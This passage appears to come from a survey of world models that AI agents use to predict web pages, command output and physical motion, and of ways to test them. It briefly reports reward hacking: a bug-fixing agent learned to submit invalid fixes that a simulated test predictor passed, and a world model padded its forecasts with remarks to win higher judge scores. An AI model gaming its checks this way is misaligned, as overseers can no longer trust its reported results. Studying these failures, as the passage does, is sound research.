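where $h_t$ is everything the agent has observed and done so far, and $b_t(x)$ is the probability of each hidden state given that history. If an item is still in stock in nine out of ten sessions that look the same, the right forecast for clicking "buy" is a confirmation page with probability 0.9 and a "sold out" message with probability 0.1. A language model that writes out a single predicted page will usually show the confirmation and give no sign of the other possibility.

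Some commands depend on hidden state more than others. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Zuo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had a file's text in its history and had to predict the output of a command that measures the file's length. The model counted the characters one by one, including line breaks, and correctly predicted 53 bytes. But it could not have used reasoning to work out the identification number that the operating system assigns to a new process.

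### From a click to a predicted page

WebDreamer, a system by Gu and colleagues, uses a language model to predict the results of possible actions on a website before the agent takes one. In their example, the agent is on a shopping site, and a language model proposes three actions: click "Office Products", click "Electronics", or type "Disk" into the search box. For each action, a second call to a language model describes in a sentence or two how the current page would change. A third call scores the imagined result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). WebDreamer repeats the simulation and scoring several times and averages the scores, so three "complete" and two "on track" results would give 0.8. "Electronics" gets the highest score, 0.8, so the agent clicks it on the real site, reads the page that appears, and repeats the process from there.

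A world model's forecast is shorter if it describes only what changes. Chae and colleagues found that even a simplified version of a web page averages about 4,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model processes), most of which stay the same after a click. To train their world model, they matched the elements of successive pages, listed what a click added, deleted or updated, and had a language model turn the list into a description.

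They also tested whether the leading language models of 2024 could already predict how an action would change a web page. Each model was given a page and an action and had to pick the true next page from two candidates. The wrong candidate was a similar page from the same session. Accuracy averaged about 55%, against 50% for guessing. The models chose actions better when given the outcomes. From ten possible actions, GPT-4o picked the right one 53% of the time when given only the current page, and 73% when also given the page that each action led to.

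WebDreamer improved on a reactive agent, which acts without looking ahead, in all three of Gu and colleagues' benchmarks.

| World model in WebDreamer | VisualWebArena (233 tasks) | Online-Mind2Web (100 tasks) | Mind2Web-Live (104 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reactive agent) | 17.6% | 26.0% | 20.2% |
| Small model before training | 17.2% | 31.0% | 19.2% |
| Same small model after training | 21.9% | 35.0% | 24.0% |
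| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 37.0% | 25.0% |

In the two middle rows, the world model changes while the planning method stays the same, which is close to the experiment that most of the robot studies lacked. Training on 3.1 million automatically collected web interactions raised the success rate by four to five percentage points. Before that training, the small model did not help on two of the three benchmarks. The samples are small, though, and the gain from 20.2% to 25.0% amounts to five tasks.

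An agent that tried actions on the real pages and then went back did slightly better than WebDreamer on VisualWebArena, completing 26.2% of tasks. It took 12 to 16 minutes per task, compared with three to four for WebDreamer, and it relied on resetting the test websites, which is impossible on a live site.

WebDreamer worked best when it looked only one step ahead. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based world models, explains that shallow lookahead takes little computation but can miss later consequences, while deep search takes much more. Prediction errors also compound with each step, which is another reason to keep lookahead short. These early web agents therefore used their world models as predictors, and their results are not evidence that the models stay coherent over long horizons.

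### Practising on predicted pages

Later projects used world models to train agents rather than to plan. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, built DreamGym, in which an agent practises on pages that a language model generates. At each step, the model receives the task, the session history and a few similar recorded steps. It reasons in writing about what the agent's action would do, then outputs the next page as a short list of elements, along with a reward of 1 if the agent has just completed the task.

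Chen and colleagues argue that practice does not have to be perfectly realistic, as long as it is varied and informative and actions have sensible consequences. Their system, DreamGym, looks for tasks that the agent completes only some of the time and generates harder variations of them. It favors these tasks because the agent learns little from those it always or never completes.

On WebShop, a simulated online shop, Chen and colleagues compared practice on predicted pages with ordinary reinforcement learning over 80,000 steps in the shop itself. They tried three agents and two learning algorithms. Across the six combinations, practice on predicted pages gave results between six points worse and two points better. When the agent then took 5,000 steps in the shop, it beat the one trained there for 80,000 steps in five of the six cases. For one agent, success rose from 65% to 75%.

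In these results, "no real interactions" means that the agent being trained had none. The world model had learned from recorded sessions on the same sites, so the training still depended on some real experience.

WebArena, a harder set of websites, is difficult to reset and therefore badly suited to reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues report success rates above 30% there, but their table shows 9.1% to 14.5% with simulation, against 4.8% to 7.3% for training on the sites themselves. This is still a clear improvement, but accurate forecasts explain only part of it. Without the generator of new tasks, success fell from 13.3% to 7.3%, no better than the best result without simulation. Removing the written reasoning had the same effect. A fairer comparison would have given the agents on the real websites a similar supply of well-chosen tasks.

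### Repairing code without running it

*SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to agents that fix bugs. These agents normally work in Docker containers, which package a project with the other software it needs to run. Storing and managing large numbers of containers takes substantial resources, and many projects fail to build in them.

SWE-World executes the actions that are easy to carry out exactly and uses language models to predict the results of the rest. When the agent reads, searches or edits files, it works in an ordinary file system. When it runs code, a language model predicts the printed output, the error messages and whether the program exits normally. Once the agent submits its fix, another language model predicts the test report and decides whether the fix passes. This removes one source of compounding error, because each prediction is based on the agent's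 actual code.

A 32-billion-parameter coding model improved from solving 6.2% of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test set, to solving 52.0%, and eventually 68.2%.

| Stage | Bugs solved |
|---|---|
| Original model | 6.2% |
| After imitating 5,700 successful sessions by stronger agents | 52.0% |
| After reinforcement learning inside the simulation | 55.0% |
| After choosing the best of eight attempts | 68.2% |

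Imitation of the stronger agents accounts for about three quarters of the rise. Those agents recorded their sessions in the simulation. When Sun and colleagues had the same agents record 5,700 sessions in real containers instead, the resulting model solved 51.4% of the bugs, against 52.2% in the matched run with simulated sessions, a difference of four bugs. The simulation was an adequate substitute for containers, but the skill came from the stronger agents. The 6.2% baseline also comes from different agent software, so part of the rise may have nothing to do with training.

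Reinforcement learning inside the simulation added only three points. The last 13 points came from having the test-predicting model choose among eight attempts. Sun and colleagues define this model's input as including the tests and the reference fix, which is the correct solution that a human programmer wrote. If the model had the same input when choosing among attempts, the 68.2% result is little evidence of how well the system would handle bugs that nobody has fixed yet. The model that predicts program output also receives the reference fix, but the agent never does.

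Another experiment measured the simulation's accuracy more cleanly by keeping the agent the same and changing only the source of its feedback. The agent solved 68.4% of the bugs with real output, 60.2% at best with predicted output, and 55.2% with predictions from the smaller simulator that had produced the training sessions. Every final fix was checked with real tests. The smaller simulator's predictions therefore lowered the agent's success rate by about 13 points, even though they had been good enough for making training examples. This is probably because Sun and colleagues kept only the sessions that passed the simulated tests, which removed many where a wrong prediction had misled the agent.

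The test predictor's verdicts were right about three quarters of the time, and about a fifth of the fixes it approved would have failed. A version that gave its verdict without first reasoning in writing was less accurate. After about 20 training steps, an agent training against this version began submitting short, invalid fixes that the predictor wrongly passed. This is model exploitation, similar to the movements that made fireballs fade in Ha and Schmidhuber's game.

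### One model for seven kinds of software

The models in DreamGym and SWE-World were each built for a particular kind of environment. Zuo and colleagues on the Qwen team at Alibaba, a Chinese company, trained a single world model for seven kinds: web search, command-line terminals, software engineering, Android phones, websites, desktop operating systems, and tools that agents call through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to other programs. The model represents screens as structured text, without images. It comes in versions with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters, and Qwen has released the weights of the smaller one.

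Training used more than 10 million recorded sessions and had three stages. In the first, the model learned to predict the environment's next response. It also trained on specialist texts in subjects such as law and medicine, because simulating a hospital's records system, for example, requires some medical knowledge. This stage gave little weight to responses that merely repeated the agent's request. In the second stage, the model learned from about 7,000 selected examples to reason in writing before each prediction. The third stage used reinforcement learning. Most of the reward came from another language model that compared the prediction with the real response, and the rest came from programs that checked specific facts.

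Two problems arose during training. First, screen recordings often show no change after a click, usually because the system was slow. A model trained on these steps learns to copy the old screen whatever the agent does, which is a failure of intervention sensitivity, so Zuo and colleagues removed them. As a result, buttons in the simulator may respond more reliably than they do in practice. Second, the model learned to add remarks to its forecasts about how well the operation had gone, to get higher scores from the judge. The programmatic checks and stricter instructions to the judge made this less effective.

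Zuo and colleagues built AgentWorldBench to measure the result, using 2,170 steps from real sessions by five strong agents. For each step, the world model receives the real history and the agent's next action, and predicts the environment's response. A language model compares this prediction with the real response and rates the prediction's format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality. These ratings are combined into a score out of 100.

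The larger model scored 58.7, just ahead of GPT-5.4 with 58.3. World-model training raised the larger model's score by four points and the smaller one's by almost nine, a more informative comparison than the one with GPT-5.4. Web search was the hardest environment, with a best score of 37.8, and factual accuracy was the lowest of the five ratings.

Zuo and colleagues applied the third training stage to a general-purpose model using terminal sessions alone, and its score on web search rose from 20.2 to 32.0. They conclude that the model had learned how environments respond in general. Some of the improvement may also have come from learning what the judge rewards, because practice with a terminal cannot teach facts about the web and the gains appeared within the first ten training steps.

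AgentWorldBench tests prediction rather than simulation, because every forecast starts from the real history and a mistake at one step never affects the next. The benchmark requires an exact match when the history determines the answer, as with the contents of a file the agent has just written. It accepts any plausible answer about hidden state that predates the session, such as installed software versions. This allowance is reasonable, but it means that a high score does not show that the simulated computer has the same contents as the real one.

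### Simulated practice against real practice

Zuo and colleagues report that agents trained in their simulator can outperform agents trained only in real environments. Only one of their training experiments in the table below includes training in the real environment.

| Test of the trained agent | Before | After plain simulation | After steered simulation | After real environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
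| Tool Decathlon (using office and other software) | 32.4 | 31.5 | 36.1 | – |
| MCPMark (using tools through MCP) | 21.5 | 24.6 | 33.8 | – |
| WideSearch (collecting facts from the web) | 34.0 | – | 50.3 | 45.6 |

In steered simulation, written instructions control how the world model behaves. For WideSearch, the model creates a fictional world based on a database of several hundred rows. It returns search results that hint at the answer without giving it in full, so the agent has to open the pages. Because the facts are fictional, the agent cannot answer from memory and is less likely to pick up false beliefs about the real world.

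The number of pages the agents opened explains much of the difference in the last row. Over 60 training steps, the agent in simulation went from opening about 2.5 pages per task to 4, while the agent with a real search engine went from 2.5 to 1.5 because real search results often contained enough information on their own. The simulation was therefore less realistic in a way that helped training. This supports the narrower claim that well-designed exercises can work better than ordinary practice. Shortening a real search engine's results could have a similar effect, and without that comparison it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the world model.

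In the other two rows, plain simulation did not improve scores on Tool Decathlon and barely improved them on MCPMark. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to the simulator having too little information to respond faithfully. The steered version received both a summary of the hidden state, such as the database's contents and the user's permissions, and instructions to inject errors and withhold results. The comparison therefore cannot separate the benefit of knowing the hidden state from that of harder exercises.

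An experiment with OpenClaw, a platform for general-purpose agents that was absent from the world model's training, gives better evidence that the world model itself helps. Zuo and colleagues trained the same agent with two simulators. Its score on one benchmark stayed at about 48 with a general-purpose language model as the simulator, but rose to 55 with the specialised world model.

They also trained an agent to predict responses itself, with no practice at acting. It then did better on all seven agent benchmarks they tried, rising from 33.3% to 39.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. In one task, a mail server kept rejecting messages to a mailing list. Before the training, the agent wrongly expected the server to route messages before checking the recipient, so it changed the routing settings until it ran out of time. Afterwards, it predicted that the check came first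 and fixed the list of recipients. They compared the trained agent with the same agent before this training, so some of the gain might come from extra practice at reasoning of any kind.

### World models written as code

A language model can write a simulator in code instead of acting as one. The main advantage is consistency. For example, a program with a stock counter will reject an order for an item that has sold out, which a language model simulating the shop might accept. Zuo and colleagues mention a 2025 system by Lehrach and co-workers that translates the rules of a game into a Python program, which a planner then uses to search for good moves. They also mention Agent World Model (AWM), which generates environments in code for training agents.

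In such a simulator, a rollout cannot contain a move that the program rejects. Running the same actions twice gives the same result unless the code includes randomness. Compounding error also largely disappears because the program stores the full state exactly.

The guarantee covers only the rules as written. If the language model misunderstood when a player may castle in chess, the program will consistently apply the wrong rule, and a planner may well exploit it to win. The approach is also limited in scope because, as Zuo and colleagues point out, someone has to be able to specify the environment as a program, which is impractical for a web search engine. SWE-World combines a real file system with predicted program output, which suggests a sensible compromise in which code handles whatever it can handle exactly and a language model predicts the rest.

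### Which level 2 conditions the studies tested

A simulator, as Chu and colleagues use the term, must meet three conditions. Most of these studies tested those conditions only indirectly, by measuring an agent's success.

| Study | Long-horizon coherence | Intervention sensitivity | Constraint consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | No, one step ahead | Indirectly, through the choice between actions | No |
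| Chae and colleagues | No, one step ahead | In part, by matching an action to the next page | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Indirectly, through practice over many steps | Indirectly, through the same practice | In part, through a language model's ratings |
| Sun and colleagues | Yes, over whole repair sessions, with files kept exact | Indirectly, through feedback on changing code | In part, by comparing predicted and real test verdicts |
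| Zuo and colleagues, AgentWorldBench | No, each forecast starts from real history | In part, one real action per history | Yes, where the history fixes the answer |

The most direct test of intervention sensitivity would be to save a copy of a computer's state, run two different commands from it, and check whether the world model predicts both outcomes and the difference between them. None of the results above comes from such a test. The test is difficult with a robot because nobody can put a cup back in exactly the same state, but with software it requires little more than a container.

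### Agents that had a perfect simulator

A world model could meet all three conditions and still not help if the agent does not know how to use it. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, tested this by giving agents a perfectly accurate simulator, a copy of the environment in which they could try an action before taking it for real. The tasks were two grid puzzles, finding the way through a building, and handling objects with a simulated robot arm. Nine models that accept both text and images attempted the tasks with and without the simulator.

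Average success fell by four to eight points for six of the nine models, did not change for one, and rose by one or two points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. GPT-5 gained more on the two puzzles, going from 77% to 89% on one and from 6% to 14% on the other. Since the forecasts were correct by construction, the losses must have come from how the agents used them.

The models differed widely in how often they called the simulator. Llama 4 Maverick used it in 99.6% of the agent tasks, yet its success fell the most. GPT-5 used it in 21%, and the smallest Qwen model in 7%. Calls were even rarer in a second set of tests, where the models answered questions about images and the simulator was a video generator. GPT-5 never called it, and access to it barely changed any model's accuracy. However, the video generator sometimes produced flawed pictures, so these results are weaker evidence about the agents.

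Qian and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the failures. In the agent tasks, the models often got stuck in loops, planned repeatedly without acting, or misread the simulator's output. Many used the simulator to confirm a first guess instead of comparing alternatives. Attempts with more simulator calls succeeded less often, but harder tasks may simply prompt more calls. Results got worse again when Qian and colleagues instructed the agents to simulate before every action, which is stronger evidence that using the simulator hurt performance.

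This seems to contradict the gains from WebDreamer, which also simulates before every action. One difference is that WebDreamer follows a fixed procedure: it generates several candidate actions, simulates each one, scores them separately and takes the best. Qian and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves what to simulate and how to interpret the result, while real and simulated events accumulated in the same history. The researchers recommend something closer to the fixed procedure, with separate modules for deciding and for checking results. They also recommend training agents to use a simulator well.

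None of the tasks involved websites or other ordinary software, and stronger models have appeared since. The small gains for the GPT-5 models suggest that the problem may shrink as agents improve. For now, a developer who adds a world model to an agent should compare the agent's success with and without it, even if the world model's forecasts are accurate.

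## Tests of whether models have learned the rules of their environment

A model can forecast correctly because it has learned the rule behind a situation, or because the situation resembles something in its training data. These are hard to tell apart on familiar cases, but the difference matters for planning, which involves predicting the results of actions that nobody has recorded. Researchers therefore train models on environments whose rules they know exactly, then test them on cases where following the rules and copying the training data would give different answers.

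### Balls that obey simple mechanics

*How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested whether video models had learned the rules of motion. A simulator produced clips of coloured balls that moved at a steady speed, collided or fell in an arc. The models received the first three frames, which are enough to work out each ball's speed, and generated the rest. Software measured the speeds in the generated clips and compared them with the simulator's. The training sets ranged from 30,000 to 3 million clips, and the models from 22 million to 310 million parameters.

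For steady motion at sizes and speeds within the training range, the largest model with the most data had an average speed error of 0.012. The measuring software alone accounts for about 0.010, so this is nearly perfect. Outside the training range, the same model's error was 0.427. More data did not reliably help, as the medium-sized model's error fell from 0.433 to 0.328 and then rose to 0.358 as the training set grew a hundredfold.

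Kang and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they tested models on new combinations of familiar objects. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight kinds of object, such as jars and bars, which fell and hit each other. That makes 70 combinations, ten of which were held back for testing. After the largest model had trained on six combinations, people judged 67% of its clips of the held-back combinations physically abnormal. The figure was 18% after training on 30 combinations and 10% after training on 60. Each combination came with 100,000 clips, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of more variety from that of more data.

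Kang and colleagues attributed the failures to the models imitating the closest training example. A model trained only on fast balls made a slow ball speed up. When the training set also included mirror images of the clips, a slow ball sometimes reversed direction after the third frame, apparently because a fast ball going the other way was the closest match. Another model, trained on red balls and blue squares, turned a blue ball into a square, and it made this kind of change in all 1,400 test cases. Across such tests, the models matched cases by colour first, then size, then speed, then shape. This order is a problem for a robot picking up a cup, because the cup's shape matters far more to the grasp than its colour.

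### A street map learned from taxi turns

Checking whether each predicted step is legal is a weak test of whether a model has learned the rules. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

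The main experiment trained models on directions for trips through Manhattan, each giving a start, a destination and a list of turns. Some models learned from shortest routes and others from random walks. All of them almost always predicted legal turns, and the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path on 97% of new trips.

One stricter test compares two routes that end at the same corner, with the same destination still ahead. The legal ways to continue are the same after both routes, and the test measures how far the model's predictions reflect this. Another test adds detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with a different legal one.

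| Training routes | Agreement after two routes to the same corner (1 is perfect) | Valid trips, no detours | Valid trips, 1% of turns replaced | Valid trips, 75% of turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 74% |

Vafa and colleagues also drew a map from the random-walk model's trips. It contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. Random errors could not explain these flaws, because adding them at the same rate to correct trips gave a much cleaner map.

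Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a good map inside the same random-walk model. For 99.6% of corners, they could read the taxi's current position from the model's internal activity at least 90% of the time. When they changed that position to a different corner, the model usually took the turn that would be right from there, so it was evidently using the map. But it could lose track of its position late in a long trip when the destination was still far off. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of one test. The model's internal descriptions of thousands of corners overlap, and in these situations the signal for the true corner can fade until the signal for a wrong one is stronger.

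Strengthening the position signal raised success on the hardest detour test from 63% to 72%. More than a quarter of trips still failed, so either the diagnosis or the repair is incomplete. Beckmann and colleagues also found that the model trained on shortest routes did lack a good map, with only 13% of corners readable to the same standard. Knowing whether a model has a bad map or loses track of its position helps an engineer fix it, but a planner using the model gets an impossible route in either case.

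### Orbits without a law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested how well a model can apply its knowledge to a new task. They trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly (an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect). The simulated planets obeyed Newton's law of gravitation, $F = Gm_1m_2/r^2$, in which the force depends on the two masses and the distance between them.

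The researchers then gave the network a small number of true forces and trained it briefly to predict the rest. A model that had organised its knowledge around masses and distances should need few examples for this, but the network did badly. The researchers next used a program to search for a formula that fitted the network's predictions, and it found a different one for each of five groups of solar systems. None resembled the law of gravity, and three depended only on the mass of one body. The same search recovered the correct law from a comparison model that had the true masses and positions, so the search method did not cause the wrong formulas.

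Such networks may instead learn which moves are legal next. When Vafa and colleagues trained models of the board game Othello to reconstruct the board, the models often got the board wrong but still had the right set of legal next moves. The taxi model similarly groups corners by which turns they allow. Beckmann and colleagues regard this as a useful safeguard, since mixing up two such corners causes no immediate illegal turn. That seems right for a predictor, but a simulator needs more, because two positions with the same legal moves now can lead to very different ones five moves later.

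Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the orbit result reflects how the network received its data. The original set-up cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated them as unrelated symbols, so the network had to learn from scratch which positions are neighbours, and it did so poorly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary continuous coordinates and added noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to tolerate its own errors. It then predicted orbits well, but its internal quantities were those of an ellipse, the shape Kepler used to describe orbits. The force appeared clearly only when they restricted the network to the last two positions. For a short time step $\Delta t$, two positions are enough because

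$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} + \frac{\vec F}{m}\,\Delta t^2.$$

Here $\vec r_t$ is the planet's position at step $t$, and $\vec F/m$ is the force on it divided by its mass. The first two terms continue the planet's present motion, and the force term changes it.

This result is weaker than it looks, because the equation suggests that a network given only two positions can hardly predict the third without computing something proportional to the force. The simulated planets also all orbited a star with the same gravitational strength, so the network never had to learn how gravity depends on mass. Liu and colleagues looked for the force inside the network, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network could use it.

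The network with the longer memory, which had learned ellipses, made the more accurate long-range predictions. But the formula for an ellipse does not help if a spacecraft fires its engine, because it has no term for that action. A model can therefore forecast an undisturbed system extremely well and still fail on intervention sensitivity.

### Video generators in 2025 and 2026

Outsiders don't know what large commercial video generators were trained on, so they can't cleanly test them beyond the range of their training data. Researchers instead prompt the generators for many kinds of physical event and count the failures. *PhyWorldBench* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,050 prompts in 50 subcategories, from linear motion to collisions and fluids. People judged the videos that twelve models produced from these prompts. A video passed only if it showed the right objects and event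 and every physical effect listed for that prompt. The best model was Pika 2.0, with 26.2% of its videos passing, compared with 20.8% for OpenAI's Sora-Turbo.

These figures count a video as a failure if it doesn't follow the prompt or if it gets the physics wrong. Pika showed the right objects and event in only 52% of its videos, and about half of those also got the physics right. Wanx-2.1 passed only 18.9% of prompts overall, but when it showed the right objects and event, it got the physics right slightly more often than Pika, at 56%. Pika's overall lead therefore came from following prompts. The models had particular trouble with sudden changes, and would show a falling glass landing intact, for example. When prompts asked for impossible physics, such as wine under reversed gravity, the models mostly produced something ordinary. Gu, Liu and colleagues take this as a sign of imitation,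 but it is weaker evidence than the failures on realistic prompts, since a robot's world model never needs reversed gravity.

Writing the physical consequences into the prompt usually raised the scores, from 12.3% to 17.7% for one open model. But *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* points out that an apple in a generated video may fall either because the model represents the dynamics of the scene or because the prompt said it would. A robot's world model receives a gripper movement without a description of its consequences.

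The models in that test are now old, and newer benchmarks increasingly take measurements. *GAUGE* (August 2026) measured acceleration in clips of a bouncing ball, where the reference value is 9.81 metres per second squared. The best video model reached 1.84, versions of Nvidia's Cosmos 3 and of Wan stayed below 0.5, and Genie 3 was close to zero. Part of the shortfall could be slow motion, because a physically correct fall shown at a quarter of its real speed would measure about 0.6. Slow motion would be a smaller fault in a film, but a robot relying on the forecast to catch the ball would still close its hand too late.

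In October, *WMEval* (2026) tested models that a user can steer. Google's Project Genie produced the correct chain of cause and effect in 3 of 15 runs of a domino test, which is consistent with a true rate of 4% to 48%. In June, *WorldRoamBench* (2026) had given Genie 3 a score of 61.5 on mechanics, well ahead of its rivals, while every open-source model scored below 8. These results don't conflict, since a model can outperform its rivals and still get most falls wrong. All three benchmarks predate Genie 4.

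*WorldRoamBench* also found that following commands and keeping a scene stable are separate skills. LingBot-World scored 90.8 for responding to actions but only 43.9 for memory. Video that looks realistic does not necessarily show accurate motion, either. *RigidBench* (2026) compared eight generators with reference videos of moving solid objects. Seedance 2.0 and its faster version followed the objects' true paths most closely but had the lowest image similarity. Wan 2.2 had the highest image similarity, so a developer choosing by that measure would have missed the two models with the most accurate motion.

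### How to score a breach, and where automatic judges err

The most direct method is to follow each object and compare its path with the rule. For object permanence, a tracker checks that a cup hidden behind a box is still there when the view clears. For interpenetration, it checks whether two solid bodies ever occupy the same space. Conservation laws are harder to check. Suppose a 2 kg ball moving at 3 metres per second hits a resting 1 kg ball, and they move off in the same direction at 1 and 3 metres per second. The total momentum has dropped from 6 to 5, which is impossible without an outside force, but few viewers would notice. At 1 and 4 metres per second, momentum would be conserved. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) applies measurements to 40 controlled tasks in areas including mechanics, optics and changes of phase.

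Measuring is difficult in cluttered scenes, so many benchmarks use questions instead. *WorldModelBench* (2025) gives one point for each of five laws that a clip obeys. *RoboProbe* (2026), which tests world models for robots, uses an automatic judge to check whether anything starts moving spontaneously, and whether any object passes through another or sinks into a wall or floor. Both test conservation of mass by checking whether objects deform irregularly. This is a loose substitute, because half the water could disappear as a jug empties smoothly into a glass without anything deforming.

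The judge is usually a vision-language model, and these models judge physics poorly unless the question is specific. For PhyWorldBench, Gu, Liu and colleagues compared several models' judgments with human ratings, on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect agreement scores 100. The models scored between 60 and 62 on physics. They tended to explain away impossible events, perhaps because they had been trained mainly on real footage, which shows only possible events. Telling the judge that the video was AI-generated, and having it describe the scene before judging it, raised the score to 75 and barely changed the share of correct videos that it wrongly failed.

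Meng, Cai and colleagues (2026) found in *PhyMetric* that three judges did no better than chance when asked only whether a clip was physically plausible, and that one could be confident yet wrong half the time. Specific questions worked better. For a clip of someone slicing a tomato, the judge is asked whether the knife touches the tomato and whether the tomato then separates. The judge also gets a note on what should happen, which matters because colliding steel balls should behave differently from colliding lumps of clay.

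The choice of frames can also cause errors. PhyWorldBench gives its judge eight evenly spaced frames, which can easily miss the moment of impact. Meng and colleagues pick frames around the expected time of the event, based on a reference clip. If the generated event comes early or late, those frames may show the wrong moment.

### Is scale enough?

Kang and colleagues conclude that larger models and more data alone will not teach a video model physical laws. The survey *World Models* (2026) similarly concludes that current generators have learned patterns consistent with physics, such as that things usually fall, but that nothing forces their output to obey a law. Beckmann and colleagues found that a much smaller version of the taxi model got lost less often than the large one.

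Other researchers put more weight on what scaling up models has already achieved. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) credits Google's Veo 3 with generating a basketball that bounces downstairs in keeping with gravity and momentum. But a model could produce a good clip of such a common event either by learning the rules or by copying similar training examples. *Thinking in Frames* (2026) has stronger evidence. A video model trained on square-grid mazes could also find diagonal paths through irregular mazes without crossing walls, although it succeeded less often. It could not have done this just by copying the grid examples, but its earlier general training might have included similar drawings.

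Much of the disagreement comes from treating all additional data alike, when it helps a great deal only if it fills gaps in the range the training set covers. When Kang and colleagues left the middle speeds out of one training set, the model's forecasts for medium-speed balls shifted towards one extreme or the other. The forecasts became correct as they narrowed the gap. The taxi results fit this, since models trained on random walks learned the map far better than models trained on shortest routes.

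Whether scale is enough depends on whether developers can fill the gaps in the training data that matter. Ten properties of a scene, such as weight, friction and speed, each with ten possible values, give ten billion combinations. A model that interpolates well doesn't need data on all of them, but a planner searches for high scores everywhere, including among combinations that nobody recorded. On balance, the studies show that more training on the same kind of data does not produce rules that hold outside it, but they do not show that neural networks cannot learn such rules. The models in the controlled tests were also small by current standards, and Liu and colleagues changed what their network learned without making it larger.

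Limiting a model to two time steps produced a force law for a planet in full view, but the same limit would rule out object permanence. If a cup had been behind a box for three frames, no frame in the model's input would show it.

### Penalties, built-in physics and hard checks

One remedy is to penalise breaches during training. Suppose the data pull a forecast towards placing a cup 10 mm below the surface of a table. With height $x$ in millimetres and the surface at zero, training with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ minimises

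$$(x+10)^2 + \lambda x^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad x = -\frac{10}{1+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$ the cup sinks 5 mm, and with $\lambda = 9$ it sinks 1 mm. It still sinks slightly under any finite penalty. A penalty also acts only on situations that come up in training, so it makes breaches rarer there but guarantees nothing in other situations. *PhysRVG* (2026) takes a similar approach using reinforcement learning, and detects collisions in a clip from sudden jumps in an object's acceleration. A model can learn to exploit any such score, as the code-repairing agent did when it learned to submit invalid fixes that passed its simulated tests.

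Building the rules into the model gives a stronger guarantee. If a physics engine computes the motion, every rollout obeys the engine's equations, at any speed. This can also greatly reduce the data needed. *Programmatic Video Prediction Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on Kang and colleagues' test of steady motion outside the training range, a method based on explicit programs did better with 10 or 100 clips than video models did with up to 3 million. As with world models written as code, the guarantee covers only the rules that someone put in. A rigid-body engine will treat the water in a full cup as if it were frozen, and an engine with the wrong friction value will produce forecasts that obey its equations but are still wrong.

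Built-in geometry is a weaker form of the same idea. *What Happens Next?* (2025) predicts the paths of points on objects instead of pixels, on the hypothesis that generating every pixel makes solid objects wobble and change shape. This removes one source of implausible motion, but two predicted paths can still take one object through another.

A hard check examines each forecast when the model runs, and rejects or corrects any that breaks a rule. With a perfect checker, no breach of that rule can reach the planner. A perfect checker is often achievable for digital rules, but a checker for video has to infer positions from images and will make mistakes. If it misses 2% of breaches and a planner considers 50 attractive plans that each depend on a breach, the chance that at least one gets through is 64%. Hard checks also suit only rules that nothing can break, which excludes most social norms.

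Even a perfect check ensures only that the planner's forecasts are possible. When Beckmann and colleagues switched off the part of the taxi model that represents the direction of the destination, the model still made legal turns but seldom reached distant addresses.

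## Measuring whether a simulation leads to better decisions

A world model's predictions can be consistent with every rule of its environment and still be useless for choosing between two actions. To find out whether a model improves decisions, researchers have to make decisions using its forecasts and observe the results. Many developers instead report how good the generated video looks.

### What visual scores measure

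Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) is a common score for generated video. A pretrained network turns each clip in a set of real videos, and each clip in a set of generated ones, into a list of numbers describing its appearance and motion. The score then compares the average $\mu$ and the spread $\Sigma$ of the real set (r) and the generated set (g):

$$\text{FVD} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big).$$

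A lower score is better, and zero means the two sets have the same average and spread. Fréchet Inception Distance makes the same comparison for still images.

FVD does not measure whether a generated clip matches the robot's action. Suppose a robot pushes a cup to the left in 50 recordings and to the right in 50 others. A model that shows the cup moving left when the robot pushes right, and vice versa, could generate exactly the same 100 videos. Its FVD would be zero, but a planner that relied on it would push the cup the wrong way every time.

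Other scores compare each generated clip with a recording of what followed the same actions. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) measured the average squared difference between pixels, which would expose the swapped pushes. But if the cup fills only 1% of the picture, a model can get the arm and the table right and leave out the cup with little effect on the average. Quevedo and colleagues therefore also proposed scoring the arm's pixels and the object's pixels separately.

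### Two metrics for decisions

Chu and colleagues consider visual scores weak indicators of whether a model can support an agent, and they propose two metrics more closely tied to the agent's decisions. One is the action success rate, the share of tasks that an agent completes in the real environment when its planner chooses actions from the model's rollouts. Users care about this rate, but it measures the model and the planner together, so a developer also needs the agent's success rate without the model.

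Counterfactual outcome deviation (COD) is their measure of intervention sensitivity. A tester gives the model two action sequences that differ only at step $k$ and measures the distance $d$ between the predicted final states:

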